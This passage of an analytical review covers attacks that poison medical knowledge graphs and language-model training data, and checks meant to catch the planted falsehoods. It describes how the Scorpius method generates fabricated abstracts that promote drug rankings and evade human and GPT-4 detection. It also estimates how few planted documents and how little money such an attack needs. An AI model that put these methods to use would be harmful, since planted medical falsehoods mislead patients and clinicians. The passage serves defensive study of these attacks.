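An outside attacker would have to create the link by publishing a paper, so the team next tested the programs that extract links from text. They took real abstracts, replaced the drug and disease with a pair that had no link in the graph, and ran four extraction methods on the altered abstracts. At least 30 percent of the pairs became linked. At least 20 percent still became linked when a program had also replaced 60 percent of the other words, leaving much of the text as nonsense.

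The full attack, Scorpius, produces readable text. It chooses a missing link that would raise the drug's rank without looking suspicious, has ChatGPT write an abstract around it, and uses a smaller biomedical model, BioBART, to rewrite the abstract so that the extraction program finds the link. For 71.3 percent of drug–disease pairs, adding one such abstract moved the pair from the top 1,000 into the top ten. Human evaluators could not easily distinguish the abstracts from ones people had written. A detector based on GPT-4 also did poorly, and 78.2 percent of the fabricated abstracts passed even at a strict setting.

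Yang and colleagues simulated the attack without publishing any false papers, and they measured drug rankings rather than the safety of a chatbot's answers. But the screen that Alber and colleagues built would be easier to fool in one respect, because it checks only whether a link exists, so an attacker would not need to change any ranking. BIOS, the screen's knowledge graph, is compiled from PubMed papers. If the compiler extracted "fasting, may treat, Halden fever" from one false abstract, that could be enough to make the screen approve the advice.

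The screen is independent of the model in that it works with any chatbot, but the two can share sources. If the same fabricated paper entered both the graph and the model's training data, the model would repeat the false claim and the graph would confirm it. Such a paper can get into PubMed Central, as the one that cited bixonimania did.

Competing claims matter in a knowledge graph, as they do in training. When papers suggested different relations between the same drug and disease, the program in Yang and colleagues' experiment chose the relation by majority vote. If no other paper had discussed the pair, a single abstract determined the result. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones. Graphs built from preprints were more vulnerable than graphs of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers, while larger graphs with more kinds of entries were more resistant.

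Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that removes suspicious links. Its strictest setting weakened the attack but also discarded many genuine links. A screen that treats every missing link as a falsehood would then raise even more false alarms. Requiring several independent papers for each link would also exclude genuine links, because many true facts about rare diseases rest on one or two reports. A hospital could instead keep an old copy of the graph that new papers cannot change, but the copy would gradually become outdated.

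Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, propose a defence for systems that retrieve facts from a graph before answering. It splits a complicated question into a series of simpler ones and looks for inconsistencies between the steps. If an attacker plants one false link, that link may contradict the facts around it. The method seems less suited to a direct question about one drug and one disease, because such a question has only one step.

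### Checks that allow for gaps

Several later systems treat a gap in the graph differently. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, which labels a claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score if the graph lacks a concept in the claim. GPT-4o extracts the triplets, and the graph is a 2025 version of UMLS with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships.

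Alber and colleagues had rejected UMLS for having too few useful direct links. FAITH also accepts indirect evidence, by finding the shortest path between two concepts. The score for a claim is

S / (Σ e^(100 × PR) / u + 1 / u)

S is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. The sum has one term for each concept between the two ends of the path, and PR measures how central that concept is in the graph. A path through a very general concept, such as "disease", scores lower because almost everything connects to that concept. The last term is for the final link, and each u measures how closely the relation on its link is associated with the claimed one. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score suggests a contradiction.

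To test FAITH's scores, 20 British clinicians rated official answers and answers from two language models to 16 questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4, a common measure of word overlap. There were at most 48 different answers, three per question, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.5 to 0.8. This is good evidence that the scores are related to quality, but not that they can identify a particular dangerous sentence.

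FAITH did less well on that harder task. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, and FAITH found these claims with a precision of 65 percent and a sensitivity of 59 percent. In 83.6 percent of cases, the marked claim was among the five lowest-scoring claims. That would help a reviewer check a long answer, but not much with an answer of only six claims.

Zhou and colleagues did not test FAITH on planted falsehoods, some of which it would label "unverifiable" and leave unscored. A claim about bixonimania would get this label because the disease is not in the graph. Alber and colleagues' rule would tend to flag that claim and other unfamiliar falsehoods, but it also produces many false alarms, which FAITH avoids. A chatbot could show users the "unverifiable" label, which would at least make clear that nobody had checked the claim.

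FAITH is also sensitive to errors in the graph. Its performance fell when Zhou and colleagues added random false links equal to 20 percent of the total, and when they deleted 20 percent of the concepts. An attacker would add far fewer links and choose them to support one particular claim, so the average performance might not change.

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, combine a graph with a second source of evidence. Their system first estimates how strongly the retrieved documents support a claim, as a probability p. It then calculates a support score s from the graph, and uses the graph only if p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, in other words when the documents clearly support a claim and the graph does not. In that case, it combines the two as

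logit(P) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s)

where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), and β sets the weight of the documents. Their example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved documents did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness linked to aspirin in such children, so p was 0.93. The graph gave a score of 0.05, and the combined value was 0.18, low enough to reject the claim. These numbers imply that the graph had about three quarters of the weight.

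This method can correct a falsehood from a bad web page if the graph covers the subject. Otherwise, the system relies on the documents alone, and a page about an invented disease would count as evidence for its own claims. The rule is also unreliable when the graph contains both concepts but lacks the true link between them, because a low score may then reflect that gap rather than a contradiction. The system uses the graph in exactly the cases where the documents support the claim.

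Ji and colleagues compared a graph that covered 62.7 percent of the concept pairs in their claims with a larger source that covered 94.2 percent. They report that the system labelled 34.2 percent of claims as contradicted with the smaller graph and 25.2 percent with the larger source, and they attribute the difference to false contradictions caused by gaps in the smaller graph. But the effect varied between models. For answers from Meditron3-8B, the smaller graph raised the rate from 14.6 to 27.3 percent, while the larger source lowered it to 13.5 percent. For Med-Qwen2-7B, the smaller graph cut the rate from 20.7 to 10.4 percent, almost as much as the larger source did.

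Neither direction is necessarily an improvement, because these rates count the system's own verdicts. The graphs also differed in coverage and in what they recorded about each link. A small study of claims on which the graph changed the verdict gives better evidence. The combined system agreed with human judgement on 69.8 percent of these claims, compared with 63.4 percent for the documents alone, but was still wrong by human judgement on about three in ten.

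The system does support the argument that such checks can be cheap. Ji and colleagues trained small models to imitate GPT-4.1's work, and they process a claim in about 0.3 seconds for $0.0004, compared with 2.1 seconds and $0.02 for GPT-4.1. The small models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4 percent of claims overall, but they are weak at recognising contradictions, with an F1 score of only 41.3 percent. The overall figure largely reflects the most common kind of case, as it did in the test of the original screen.

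A general graph also contains no information about the individual patient. Penicillin treats many infections but is the wrong drug for someone allergic to it. *CuraView* (2026) addresses this by checking generated text against the patient's records, and distinguishes errors that contradict medical knowledge from errors that contradict the source documents. Checking against records complements checking against a graph, since a patient's record would reveal a missed allergy but would not refute a false claim about vaccines in general.

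### Filtering text before training

Removing the false text before training would make later repairs unnecessary. The knowledge-graph screen is a poor tool for this, because false articles are rare in a training set. By the earlier estimate, false articles were 2 to 3 percent of the mentions of vaccines at the lowest dose. If the screen performed as it did on the test passages, it would discard more than half of the genuine texts that mention vaccines, and only about 4 percent of the discarded texts would be false.

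Filters that select by topic can work very well. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

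The largest filtered models did about as well as chance on MedQA and MedMCQA, and their answers to common health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as those of models trained on unfiltered data. Their scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. A model trained on data with medical tokens replaced needed about 7,000 times as much computing as one trained on unfiltered data to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were removed instead, the model needed about 30 times as much.

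An attacker may poison training data by adding one false sentence to the comments under an otherwise useful page. A filter that works on tokens could remove only that sentence, while one that works on whole documents must either keep the sentence or discard the page.

But Rathi and Radford's classifier detects medical text whether or not it is true. A fabricated trial uses the same vocabulary as a real one, so the filter would remove both, and a chatbot that has learned no medicine is no safer for a patient who asks about chest pain. Removing only the fabricated trial would require a way to tell it from the real one, which is the problem the knowledge graph was meant to solve.

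A more selective topic filter could remove medical passages from the open web and keep those from journals and health agencies. Most of the medical content in The Pile would remain. The model would lose many accurate pages written for patients, and might become worse at explaining medicine in ordinary language. It would still learn from papers such as the one that cited bixonimania. To measure how much protection this gives, a developer could train one model with the unmoderated medical text and one without it, adding the same false articles to the web portion of both training sets.

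Even a good filter may give less protection against an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents. Rathi and Radford show that filtering out most medical text keeps a model from learning medicine as a whole, but that takes a great deal of text, while learning a single false claim may take very little. If a filter removed 95 percent of planted documents, an attacker who needed 250 in the training data would have to plant 5,000. That might be a real obstacle for the simplest backdoors, but Alber and colleagues could have generated 5,000 false medical articles for less than $10.
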